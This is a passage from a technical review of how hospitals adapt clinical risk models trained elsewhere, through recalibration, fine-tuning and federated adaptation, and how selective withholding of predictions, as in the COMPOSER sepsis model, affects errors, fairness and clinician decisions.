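Changing the threshold is enough if clinicians see only a flag, not the predicted risk. *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022) compared three ways of using a ready-made COVID-19 screening model at four British hospital groups: unchanged, with a threshold chosen on local data, and after fine-tuning. All three gave clinically effective results.

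A hospital can set a threshold that only limits the workload, such as flagging the 10% of patients with the highest scores, without outcome data. But if the model has to catch 85% of sick patients, the hospital needs data on enough sick patients to check that it does. With 20 sick patients, an estimate of 85% has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 69% to 100%.

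### Correcting the intercept

A logistic model adds up its weighted variables and a constant, the intercept, to get a patient's log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Changing the intercept moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount, which is the right correction for pure prevalence shift. The same correction works for any model that outputs a risk, because the hospital can convert the risk to log-odds, add the correction and convert back.

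Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury*, provide a good example. They simulated a federation of four Chinese hospitals to predict complications in surgical patients aged 65 or over, and tested the models at a fifth hospital in Beijing. Delirium, a state of acute confusion, affected 13.8% of patients in the training data but only 5.7% at the outside hospital. Under pure prevalence shift, the log-odds should change by

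ln(0.057/0.943) − ln(0.138/0.862) = −2.806 + 1.832 = −0.974.

A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25. Multiplying these by e^−0.974, or 0.378, gives odds of 0.094 and a risk of 8.6%. The hospital could get the same decisions by leaving the output unchanged and adjusting the threshold. If it wants to act when the true risk is above 20%, it can set the threshold at 40%.

This calculation needs only the two incidences, but it can go wrong if the shift isn't purely in prevalence. Suppose fewer patients became delirious because they were younger and had shorter operations. The model uses both variables, so it would already predict lower risks, and subtracting 0.97 as well would correct for the same difference twice.

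It is safer to estimate the correction from the model's predictions and the patients' outcomes. The hospital fits

ln(*p*_new/(1 − *p*_new)) = *a* + ln(*p*_old/(1 − *p*_old)),

where *a* is the only free number. The best-fitting *a* makes the predicted risks add up to the observed number of cases. If the model already accounts for the lower incidence, *a* comes out near zero.

In the delirium study, the models overestimated risk at the outside hospital. The calibration curves lay mostly below the ideal line and the calibration intercepts were negative, although both had been close to ideal on held-out records from the training hospitals. Wang and colleagues had calibrated the models' output on the training hospitals' data, and that calibration did not transfer to the outside hospital. Ranking was less affected, with an AUROC of 0.70 at the outside hospital and 0.73 at the training hospitals.

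The outside hospital had only 20 delirium cases among 353 patients, so any correction is imprecise. The standard error of *a* is roughly 1/√(353 × 0.057 × 0.943), or 0.23. If the estimate were −0.97, its 95% interval would run from about −1.42 to −0.52. The corrected risk for a patient with a predicted risk of 20% could then range from 6% to 13%, though even the smallest correction in that interval would be better than none.

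Besides having a different prevalence, the outside hospital had patients who differed significantly from the training patients in many characteristics before and during surgery. The hospital specialises in neuroscience, and the study excluded neurosurgical patients, so those who remained may be an unusual selection of its patients. Kidney injury was slightly more common among them (6.2%, compared with 5.3% in training), so they were not simply healthier. For kidney injury, the calibration intercepts were close to zero but the slopes were below 1, so the same hospital could need a different correction for each outcome.

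It is also easy to use the wrong old incidence, because a model's risks may not match the incidence in its original training data. To help the models learn from few cases, Wang and colleagues added artificial cases until there were about 0.4 cases for every patient without the outcome, an incidence of roughly 29%. They then calibrated the output to the original data. If a federation skipped this calibration, its model's risks would match an incidence of 29%, and the log-odds would have to fall by about 1.9 instead of 0.97.

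### Adding a slope

Predictions can also be too extreme, usually because the model fitted its training data too closely. Logistic recalibration, also known as Platt scaling, estimates a slope *b* as well as the intercept:

ln(*p*_new/(1 − *p*_new)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p*_old/(1 − *p*_old)).

With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.7, a predicted risk of 80% falls to 73% and one of 5% rises to 11%. According to *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, this method assumes that the variables' relative effects stay the same but allows their absolute effects to be larger or smaller. The AUROC doesn't change as long as *b* is positive.

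Recalibration cannot repair most concept shift, because it gives the same adjusted risk to all patients who had the same predicted risk. Suppose the model predicts a 20% risk for two groups of equal size, but at the new hospital one group's true risk is 30% and the other's is 10%. The average is still 20%, so the model looks calibrated, and changing its intercept or slope cannot separate the two groups.

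In *An adaptive federated learning framework for clinical risk prediction*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2024) found signs of such differences among seven American hospitals that trained kidney-injury models together. Treatment with lispro, a fast-acting insulin, raised the predicted risk at one hospital and lowered it at the others, and aspirin strongly affected the predictions at only one hospital. Their method uses shared parameters for variables whose effects are similar at every hospital and separate ones for the rest. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since they reflect how the fitted models used the variables, but drug use does depend on local habits.

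The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that updating the intercept and slope has problems when variables have different effects in the new setting, and that researchers may then have to re-estimate each variable's effect. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* also recommends re-estimating individual effects for anyone who wants correct risks for each combination of patient characteristics, but calls that goal utopian.

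### How few patients are enough for recalibration

Recalibration can work with very little data because it estimates only one or two numbers. *MedJev* (2026) tested a model that predicts medical outcomes without training on labelled examples of the task. For death in hospital, the model's expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed risk) was 0.286. Platt scaling on 50 labelled examples reduced this to about 0.03.

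A gap of 29 percentage points is easy to shrink, so a federated model with a smaller error would gain less. Calibration error is also a lenient measure, because a model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would have almost none and still be useless for choosing whom to treat.

The number of cases matters more than the number of patients. If 3% of patients have the outcome, a sample of 100 has a 5% chance of containing no cases, which makes correction impossible. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study that recalibrates models on samples of 100 or 500 patients, counts such samples as failures. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* studied an academic hospital in Tennessee and two satellite hospitals in mostly rural areas, and found that small hospitals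 had trouble recalibrating a model on their own data. The hospitals most likely to need a federation's model may therefore also struggle to recalibrate it, which is the simplest way to adjust it.

### Why fine-tuning needs more

Fine-tuning changes the weights inside the model, so it can separate patients whom recalibration treats alike. It also estimates many more numbers. When an analyst fits *k* numbers to *n* patients by maximum likelihood, the estimation error adds about *k*/(2*n*) to the average log loss on new patients. (A patient's log loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.)

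For a last layer with 128 inputs and an intercept, *k* is 129. If 5% of patients have the outcome, predicting a 5% risk for everyone gives a log loss of 0.199, which is a useful baseline.

| Labelled patients | Added loss, intercept and slope | Added loss, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.129 |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.006 |

With 500 patients, refitting the last layer would have to improve the predictions enormously to offset the penalty. The formula is only approximate, and it is too optimistic when only 25 of the 500 patients are cases. But starting from the federation's weights and stopping early makes the penalty smaller, because the new weights stay close to the old ones.

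Studies of real models support the direction of this calculation. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* examined models that hospitals update repeatedly. Re-estimating the weights never outperformed recalibration, and it often needed substantially more data to match it.

*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) moved a model that measures a fetus's head on ultrasound images to a cheap handheld probe. Fine-tuning on very few images made the measurements worse. With more images, the error fell by about 0.75 mm each time the local dataset doubled. But neither fine-tuning nor adding a constant correction improved agreement with the hospital's records. Experts' tracings of the images differed from those records by 10.4 mm, so part of the disagreement came from the records, and no change to the model could remove it.

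None of these studies gives a number of cases above which fine-tuning becomes the better choice, and the number surely depends on the model and the shift. A hospital can use cross-validation to compare the methods on its own data. It splits its labelled patients into, say, five parts, adjusts the model with each method on four of them, measures calibration and AUROC on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test set.

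Fine-tuning also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data severely degrades the model's performance on the old data. Even if an outside hospital doesn't need the model to work elsewhere, forgetting can affect its own rare patients. If none of its 500 labelled patients has liver failure, fine-tuning can distort the federated model's predictions for the next patient who does.

### Fine-tuning at seven Toronto hospitals

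*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) covers every step from detecting a shift to repairing the model. The study used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals, five academic and two community. Every 24 hours, a neural network used 91 variables, such as laboratory results, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The team trained the model on pooled data rather than through federated learning, but moving a model to another hospital poses the same problem in both cases.

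They used MMD on the model's predictions, a form of black box shift detection. The test detected a shift when a model trained at the community hospitals was used at the academic ones, but not in the other direction. The results can differ by direction because each test used a different model's predictions. A test on the patients' measurements would normally give similar results both ways, because it compares the same two groups. The academic hospitals also had more than twice as many patient encounters, so their model had more varied data to learn from.

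The alarm for academic hospitals coincided with some loss of performance. AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07 but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26, so whether the model got worse for them depends on the measure.

Other alarms also need careful interpretation. The method found no shift when two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive version. A change in how often one hospital ordered BNP, a blood test for heart failure, did cause an alarm, and AUROC for patients with nervous system diseases fell by 0.26.

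The word "harmful" in the title is too strong for what the test can show. In an earlier analysis of the same hospitals, the team called any statistically significant shift harmful, yet one of the groups they flagged, patients aged 45 to 64, had no loss of AUROC.

Subasri and colleagues took a model trained on one type of hospital and trained only its final layer on the target hospital's data, for 1 or 10 passes. When the model came from the same type of hospital as the target, this fine-tuning improved performance at every hospital except hospital 2. The best model for hospital 2 came from leaving only hospital 3 out of the training data.

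These two hospitals differed most in their share of patients in a diagnostic group that consists mainly of palliative care. In the earlier analysis, palliative patients at hospital 2, which had a veterans' wing, were less likely than others to die during their stay, while at hospital 3 palliative care was much more common among those who died. This difference in how palliative care relates to death looks like concept shift. Fine-tuning the final layer on local outcomes could in principle teach the model the local relationship, but only if the earlier layers kept enough information to recognise palliative patients.

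It is less clear whether to train on every available hospital. In the published results, training on all seven raised AUROC by 0.04 on average at both types of hospital, and training only on community hospitals raised it by 0.05 at those hospitals. The standard deviations were 0.03 to 0.04, so the two strategies are practically tied. The earlier analysis found that using all seven hospitals made predictions at community hospitals worse. Forgetting was easier to see, because fine-tuning on more and more community data steadily lowered performance at academic hospitals.

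### Retraining after an alarm

Subasri and colleagues also simulated a model in use from March 2019 to August 2020, a period that includes the first wave of COVID-19. They compared a model that never changed, one retrained on a schedule every 7 to 60 days, and one retrained after an alarm. Retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining on a schedule.

The best settings were a threshold of *p* = 0.01, 1,000 encounters per test, and updates every 120 days using the previous 60 days of data. Training for too many passes caused forgetting and overfitting. Using all encounters worked better than using only those the model had predicted correctly or flagged.

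The advantage over scheduled retraining may come partly from retraining less often rather than from the alarm, because an interval of 120 days is longer than any of the fixed schedules. The team also seems to have chosen its settings using the same 18 months in which it measured the benefit, which would make the benefit look larger than it would be in a new period.

The reported benefit during the pandemic is hard to believe. Retraining after an alarm reportedly raised AUROC by 0.44 over the unchanged model (*p* = 0.007), but AUROCs for the diagnostic groups in the study's main analysis ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. Even if the retrained model reached 0.87, the unchanged model would have had an AUROC of 0.43, which is worse than chance. The figure may be a misprint, so it is safer to rely only on the direction of the effect.

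A single hospital would also struggle to use these settings. The seven hospitals each contributed about 1,900 patients a year on average, so one of them would take roughly six months to collect 1,000 encounters. A shift like the one the team detected in April 2020 would be over by then.

### Fine-tuning with help from the training hospitals

Ordinary fine-tuning overfits because the outside hospital has few labelled patients, while the federation has many whose data it cannot share. *Post-Deployment Adaptation with Access to Source Data via Federated Learning* (Wagner, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes FedPDA, a framework that uses both sets of patients. The training hospitals send gradients, which show how to change the model's parameters to reduce the error on their data, and the outside hospital uses these to guide its own fine-tuning. The Oxford group behind FedPDA later developed DIsoN.

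FedPDA's algorithm, StarAlign, aims to minimise

*R_T* + average of *R_k* − *δ* × (*G_T* · *Ḡ*).

Here *R_T* is the error on the outside hospital's labelled images, and *R_k* is the error at hospital *k*, which is averaged over all hospitals, including the outside one. The average discourages changes that fit a few local images but badly reduce performance elsewhere. *G_T* is the outside hospital's gradient, *Ḡ* is the average gradient over all hospitals, and *δ* sets the weight given to their agreement. The dot product *G_T* · *Ḡ* is large when the same change would reduce the error both locally and elsewhere. For example, the gradients (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a dot product of 4, while (2, 1) and (−1, 2) have a dot product of 0, so a small step that reduces one error leaves the other roughly unchanged.

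Computing the best change directly would be expensive, so each round approximates it.

1. Every training hospital receives the current model, takes 100 small training steps on its own images, and returns the average gradient.
2. For each training hospital, the outside hospital makes a copy of the model. It takes 100 pairs of steps, one on its own labelled images and one along that hospital's average gradient. It trains one more copy on its own images alone.
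3. It moves each copy only part of the way from the old model to the new result, averages the copies, and starts the next round from there.

Wagner and colleagues tested this by having the model detect cancer in images of tissue slides from five hospitals and sort photographs of skin lesions from three sources into seven types. They held out each hospital or source in turn and used labels for only 1.8% of the held-out slide images or 6% of the held-out skin photographs. The skin results are averages over the seven types, so random guessing would score about 14%.

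| Adjustment at the outside hospital | Accuracy on slides | Accuracy on skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary federated averaging) | 81.1% | 29.6% |
| New normalisation statistics, no labels | 87.9% | 34.9% |
| Purely local model | 92.0% | 33.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.6% | 37.8% |
| Joining the federation and resuming training | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| FedPDA with StarAlign | 94.9% | 43.8% |

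The method in the second row needs no outcome data. Many image networks rescale their internal values using averages and variances from the training data. When the network used statistics averaged across the training hospitals, its accuracy on slides was 59.8%. Recomputing the statistics on the outside hospital's unlabelled images raised accuracy to 87.9%, probably because much of the shift came from differences in staining and scanners.

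StarAlign beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.3 percentage points on slides and 6.0 on skin lesions. Joining the federation gave worse results on slides than fine-tuning alone, with an accuracy of only 55.2% at one hospital, so access to the original data was not enough by itself. StarAlign optimises the model for the new hospital, whereas joining the federation means averaging over all members without favouring the new one.

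The experiments may have used more labels than these percentages suggest. Wagner and colleagues selected the best versions of each model on validation data, which made up 20% of each hospital's images. If the validation images came from the outside hospital, selecting a version for the slides took about 11 times as many labels as training it. The tests measured only accuracy, so a hospital would still need to check calibration. The federation's members would also have to stay online during the adaptation.

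### When other hospitals' data stop helping

A hospital with enough data can train a model alone. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) measured how much data this takes for a foundation model, a large model trained once and reused for many tasks. They used 122,251 intensive-care hospitalisations from three American health systems, two in Chicago and one in Boston.

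The models treat a patient's record as a sequence of events, such as a low potassium result or a transfer from the emergency department, and learn to predict the next event, which requires no outcome labels. Each model then turns the first 24 hours of a stay into a representation, which a logistic regression uses to predict 12 later events, including death and the need for a ventilator.

The event models transferred well. Their average AUROC was 0.810 when they came from the same health system as the test patients and 0.785 when they came from another. The average AUROC of LightGBM, a conventional method based on decision trees, fell from 0.793 to 0.715.

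Part of this advantage may come from the design. Burkhart and colleagues' description suggests that they always fitted the final logistic regression to outcomes from the health system under test. A transferred event model would then have had the equivalent of a fine-tuned last layer, while a transferred LightGBM model had no local adjustment. In that case, the result is better evidence of how well a model works after refitting one layer than of how well it works unchanged.

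They trained an event model on two of the three health systems by federated averaging and compared it with models trained on increasing amounts of data from the third. With little local data, the federated model usually did better. Local models became competitive after about 3,000 training examples, although this point differed between health systems and measures. When the local models used all the local data, even a federated model trained on all three systems had no advantage. With the team's best federated method, its AUROC differed from the local model's by +0.001, −0.002 and −0.008 at the three systems.

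Burkhart and colleagues suggest that a hospital with little data start with a model trained across several hospitals and rely more on local training as its own data accumulate. They also cite a study in which a foundation model from Stanford, trained further on local records, quickly matched the best local performance in Boston and Toronto, so a hospital may not have to train a model from scratch.

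The figure of 3,000 is an average over outcomes that differ greatly in frequency. Among 3,000 stays, about 840 patients would need a ventilator after the first day, but only about 6 would develop severely low sodium. A local model could therefore replace the federated one for predicting ventilation long before it has enough cases to predict low sodium. A hospital that switches to a local model also has to recheck calibration.

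## Withholding predictions

A hospital can withhold the model's predictions for all patients or only for some. If it withholds them all, clinicians work as they did before, even if the model still runs in silent mode. If it withholds only some, clinicians see a risk for most patients and, for the rest, a message such as "the model defers to you". *PolypSAM-Open*, a system that outlines polyps during a colonoscopy, shows a safety flag instead of an outline when the image is unlike its training data. A system that only sends alerts may show nothing for these patients, and staff then can't tell a withheld prediction from a low risk.

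Withholding a bad prediction matters because clinicians tend to follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

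An outside hospital may lose little accuracy by withholding the model's predictions. According to the review *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, models were more accurate than human practitioners in the country or city where the models were developed (82.9% compared with 77.3%). Elsewhere, the models scored 74.1% and the practitioners 76.3%, a difference that chance could explain. These are averages over many models, so a particular model may still be worth using at a particular outside hospital.

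### The trade between coverage and error

Showing only some predictions is called selective prediction. *Coverage* is the share of patients who get a prediction, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines them with a function *g*(*x*) that is 1 if the system shows the prediction for patient *x* and 0 if it withholds it:

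coverage = average of *g*(*x*), and selective risk = average of (error × *g*(*x*)) ÷ coverage.

In this invented example, a model classifies 1,000 patients and the hospital withholds the least certain predictions first. The last column assumes that clinicians follow every prediction they see and are wrong for 20% of the patients whose predictions are withheld.

| Predictions withheld | Coverage | Wrong predictions shown | Selective risk | Wrong decisions in total |
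|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 100 |
| 100 | 90% | 65 | 7.2% | 85 |
| 250 | 75% | 38 | 5.1% | 88 |
| 500 | 50% | 15 | 3.0% | 115 |

Selective risk falls as more predictions are withheld, but the total number of wrong decisions is lowest when 100 are withheld. Withholding 500 instead of 250 removes 23 model errors but adds 50 clinician errors. A low selective risk is therefore a poor argument for a high refusal rate unless someone also measures how well clinicians do with the patients whose predictions are withheld.

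Two studies from 2026 differ widely in how many predictions had to be withheld to reduce errors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model misclassified 34 of 1,000 scans. Withholding 18 predictions removed 12 of these errors and cut the error rate from 3.4% to 2.2%. Withholding was much less efficient in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, which tested a model on images of the digestive tract with a different resolution from the training images. Accuracy rose from 68% to 85%, but only after the system withheld three quarters of the predictions. The model still missed 39% of the abnormal images in the remaining quarter.

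These systems withhold predictions when the model is uncertain, which can happen even with typical patients. *Two Machine Learning Models to Economize Glaucoma Screening Programs* uses two cut-offs, makes no prediction for patients who fall between them, and recommends ordinary screening for them instead. An outside hospital has another reason to withhold a prediction, because the patient may be unlike anyone in the training data.

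### How COMPOSER marks a patient as indeterminate

COMPOSER, a model that estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis, withholds predictions for that further reason. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, which is not federated. Its developers trained it on pooled records from one health system, UC San Diego, and tested it on later patients there and on patients at an outside hospital, Emory University Hospital. They have also used it in routine care.

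Each hour, the software goes through these steps.

1. It reduces the weight of old measurements. A value from *δ* hours ago gets the weight 2 × (1 − 1/(1 + exp(−*α*²*δ*/24))), where the model learns *α* separately for each variable. With *α* = 1, a new value has a weight of 1 and a day-old value 0.54. The aim is to use recent values without letting the model rely on how often staff measure, which differs between hospitals.
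2. A neural network turns the weighted values into a representation.
3. The software compares this representation with two reference sets from the training data, one from hours with sepsis and one from hours without. For each set, it computes a conformal p-value, which is the share of the set's examples that are at least as atypical as the new patient. An example is atypical if its representation points in a different direction from the others.
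4. If both p-values are 0.05 or less, the software marks the patient as *indeterminate* for that hour and gives no risk. Otherwise, a second network computes the risk.

Suppose each reference set has 1,000 examples. If 30 septic and 20 non-septic examples are at least as atypical as the patient, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.02, and the patient is indeterminate. If 80 non-septic examples were at least as atypical, the non-septic p-value would be 0.08, and the patient would get a prediction.

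The reference sets are not random samples. Shashikumar and colleagues chose them by how much data was missing and by how large the model's error was, with limits that favoured catching sepsis over avoiding false alarms. An indeterminate result can therefore mean that a patient is unlike those for whom the model worked well, which ties it more closely to error than a pure density score. The selection also means that a cut-off of 0.05 does not produce a refusal rate of 5%. The actual rates were several times higher in most cases, even in San Diego:

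| Share of hours marked indeterminate | Hours without sepsis | Hours with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6% to 27.8% | 12.4% to 13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6% to 16.1% | 6.5% to 9.9% |

Each range covers two groups of patients in San Diego and one at Emory, so the rates at Emory were within about three percentage points of those in San Diego. In the median group, only 1.1% of septic patients had no chance of an alert because the model withheld its predictions for all of their septic hours.

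### The effect on false alarms

COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient hour in intensive care at Emory, 85% fewer than the 0.296 raised by an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. The reduction in Emory's emergency department was 78%.

The size of this benefit is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. In intensive care, 24.3% of COMPOSER's alarms were correct, compared with 23.0% of the ordinary network's. If that share stays about the same while false alarms fall by 85%, correct alarms must fall by about as much, yet the threshold was meant to catch 80% of septic hours. The share of non-septic hours flagged also fell by only 72%, from 33.0% with the ordinary network to 9.3% with COMPOSER. Shashikumar and colleagues may have counted alarms differently for different measures.

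It is also unclear how much of the reduction in false alarms comes from withholding, because the ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements. If false alarms were spread evenly over the non-septic hours, withholding predictions for a quarter of those hours would remove only a quarter of the alarms.

The refusal rate was also little help in detecting a problem at Emory. COMPOSER withheld predictions about equally often in the Emory and San Diego emergency departments, but it caught 70.5% of septic hours at Emory, compared with 78% and 80% in San Diego. A normal refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that an alarm threshold set at one hospital works at another.

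### What the clinical study shows

UC San Diego began using COMPOSER in two emergency departments in late 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. When the model predicted a high risk of sepsis, it alerted the patient's nurse. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month and ignored about 6% of them. In over half of cases, the nurse responded that they would notify a doctor immediately.

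Boussina and colleagues estimate that the alerts lowered in-hospital mortality by 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives. Actual mortality fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The rest of the estimate comes from a statistical model that predicted mortality would otherwise have risen to 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). Such a rise is plausible for a period from December to April, but the estimate depends on that prediction. The fall was significant at only one of the two departments.

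The study had no randomisation and no comparison group from the same months, so other changes could explain the improvement. Better treatment is a plausible mechanism, though, since 53.4% of patients received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments, compared with an expected 48.4%, and patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor. Boussina and colleagues did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

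The study has two larger limitations for an outside hospital. It took place in the health system that supplied the training data. It also tested the alert as a whole, without comparing it to the same model running without the conformal step, so it cannot show whether withholding predictions saved lives.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version that still withholds predictions for unfamiliar patients. When a familiar patient's risk score falls in an uncertain range, a large language model weighs sepsis against conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure or a blood clot in the lung.

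### When refusals are evidence about the hospital

A high refusal rate is better evidence about the hospital than about its individual patients. Suppose a detector withholds 5% of predictions at hospitals like those in the federation. Among 200 patients, it should withhold about 10, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3. If it withholds 80, the excess is 23 standard deviations. Those patients probably have something in common, so looking for a shared cause is more useful than asking clinicians to assess 80 unusual patients. If 70 of them have no lactate result, for example, the likely cause is a laboratory that does not send its results to the model.

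If 80 of a hospital's 200 predictions are refused, the other 120 are doubtful too. If the scores follow a normal distribution and have simply moved upwards, this 40% refusal rate means they have moved by 1.4 standard deviations. The hospital's typical patient is then more unusual than 92% of the federation's patients but still passes the check. Withholding only the 80 most extreme predictions would leave the rest on display, including many for patients with the same underlying difference.

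The hospital can notice a high refusal rate within its first 20 patients, without waiting for 200. A detector with a true refusal rate of 5% has only a 0.3% chance of withholding five or more of those 20 predictions, while one with a rate of 40% would withhold about eight. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest using weekly or monthly refusal rates to trigger changes to the model, such as fine-tuning.

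Three things can spoil this calculation:

- The expected rate has to come from measurement. Someone who read COMPOSER's cut-off of 0.05 as a refusal rate would have raised an alarm in San Diego, where nothing was wrong.
- Repeated predictions for one patient are not independent. A single patient with missing tests can account for 40 indeterminate hours, so the hospital should count patients.
- Refusal rates differ between hospitals even when the model works. With 2,000 patients, a rate of 8% is six standard deviations above 5%, but it is unremarkable if participating hospitals left out of training range from 3% to 9%.

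Even 80 refusals do not show that the model is wrong about those patients.

### Unequal refusal across groups

Withholding predictions can most affect the patients who need attention. In the endoscopy study, most of the abnormalities that the model had not already found were in the withheld images. This is avoidable. COMPOSER withheld predictions for septic hours about half as often as for other hours, but its developers had to choose the reference sets with that aim.

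Groups that are rare in the training data are harder to protect. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that two groups get predictions equally often at every threshold only if the score has the same distribution in both. An out-of-distribution score cannot meet this condition because it is meant to be higher for rare kinds of patient. Thresholds on the model's confidence have a similar effect, withholding predictions most often from the smallest subgroups, according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026).

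Withholding some predictions can also make the remaining ones less accurate for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets, including chest X-rays on which a model had to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients may not have been diagnosed yet.

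Withholding can make this worse, as these invented figures show. Of 100 patients with fluid and no tube, the model correctly classifies 40, 20 of them with low confidence. It misses the other 60, only 10 of them with low confidence. Withholding the 30 low-confidence predictions leaves 20 correct and 50 wrong, so accuracy falls from 40% to 29%. In the experiments, average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the model withheld more. Accuracy for the worst-off group fell on one dataset, both rose and fell on three (including the X-rays), and rose on the last, but more slowly than for other groups.

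As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before withholding any predictions. Withholding then improved accuracy for all groups. This training requires group labels, so the members of a federation would need to record the relevant groups consistently.

*Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (2023) found that, depending on the model, withholding uncertain predictions about skin lesions either narrowed or widened the accuracy gap between two groups. The effect also differed between diagnoses.

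Withholding predictions more often for some groups than for others is not necessarily unfair, because withholding a wrong prediction protects the patient. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* compares three options. Waiting until the model works for everyone delays the benefit for those it already serves well. Releasing it to everyone risks harming the others, and releasing it selectively denies them any benefit it might offer. A silent run can help the hospital choose by letting it compare the error rate of the predictions it would have withheld with that of clinicians, separately for each group.

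### A missing prediction read as low risk

Clinicians can also fail to act because no system prompted them, which *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes as an error of omission. When COMPOSER sends no alert, the patient may be low-risk or indeterminate. UC San Diego Health (2024) adds that the system also sends no alert if another condition explains the pattern with higher confidence. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat indeterminate patients differently from low-risk ones. They suggest dividing indeterminate patients by risk score and amount of missing data, so that the software can recommend specific steps, such as more laboratory tests.

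An explicit message does not fully solve the problem. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 American clinicians to read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decide whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The clinicians worked on three cases without AI, then six with it. For those six, a random half of the clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. For the other half, the software replaced the wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with "the model defers to you". The table covers only decisions involving those predictions, whether shown or withheld.

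| | No AI | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding predictions removed the unneeded treatments that wrong predictions had caused, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without AI. The clinicians had acknowledged beforehand that a deferral does not indicate whether the patient has the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, or gave more weight to the conditions whose predictions they could see. The second explanation would not apply to a model that predicts a single outcome.

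Experience with similar tools may limit the rise in missed treatments, which was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had. The two groups also differed in age and training, however. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue could explain part of the rise. However, the test also favored withholding, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct, and no real detector is that precise.

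Withholding also returns work to staff. If a hospital assesses 50 patients a day and the model withholds predictions for 20% of them, clinicians have to assess 10 patients unaided. They assessed all 50 before the model arrived, so this is a problem mainly if the hospital has cut staff since. But those 10 may be harder to assess than average, and clinicians in the experiment rated cases as slightly more difficult when the software withheld a prediction.

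### Showing the prediction with a warning

Instead of withholding a doubtful prediction, a hospital can show it with a warning. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, call this selective friction and argue that British equality law favours it over withholding. If a model is uncertain more often about one group, withholding predictions means that more decisions about that group are made without the model's help. With a warning, the prediction is still available for everyone. The paper's examples are consumer credit and the risk of reoffending, not medicine, and it leaves open whether warnings lead to better decisions.

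Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) compared the two options directly in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, though not with clinicians. They asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from the Serengeti contained an animal. They used only photographs on which a model was uncertain, chosen so that it was right for exactly half. The table gives the participants' accuracy. The right-hand column is calculated from the reported averages.

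| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Notice that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Withholding the prediction and telling people so worked best, about three points better than showing it with a notice. Bondi and colleagues think the notice made people concentrate harder. This result contrasts with the clinicians' missed treatments, but each photograph required only one judgement, so no other prediction was displayed to distract people from the missing one.

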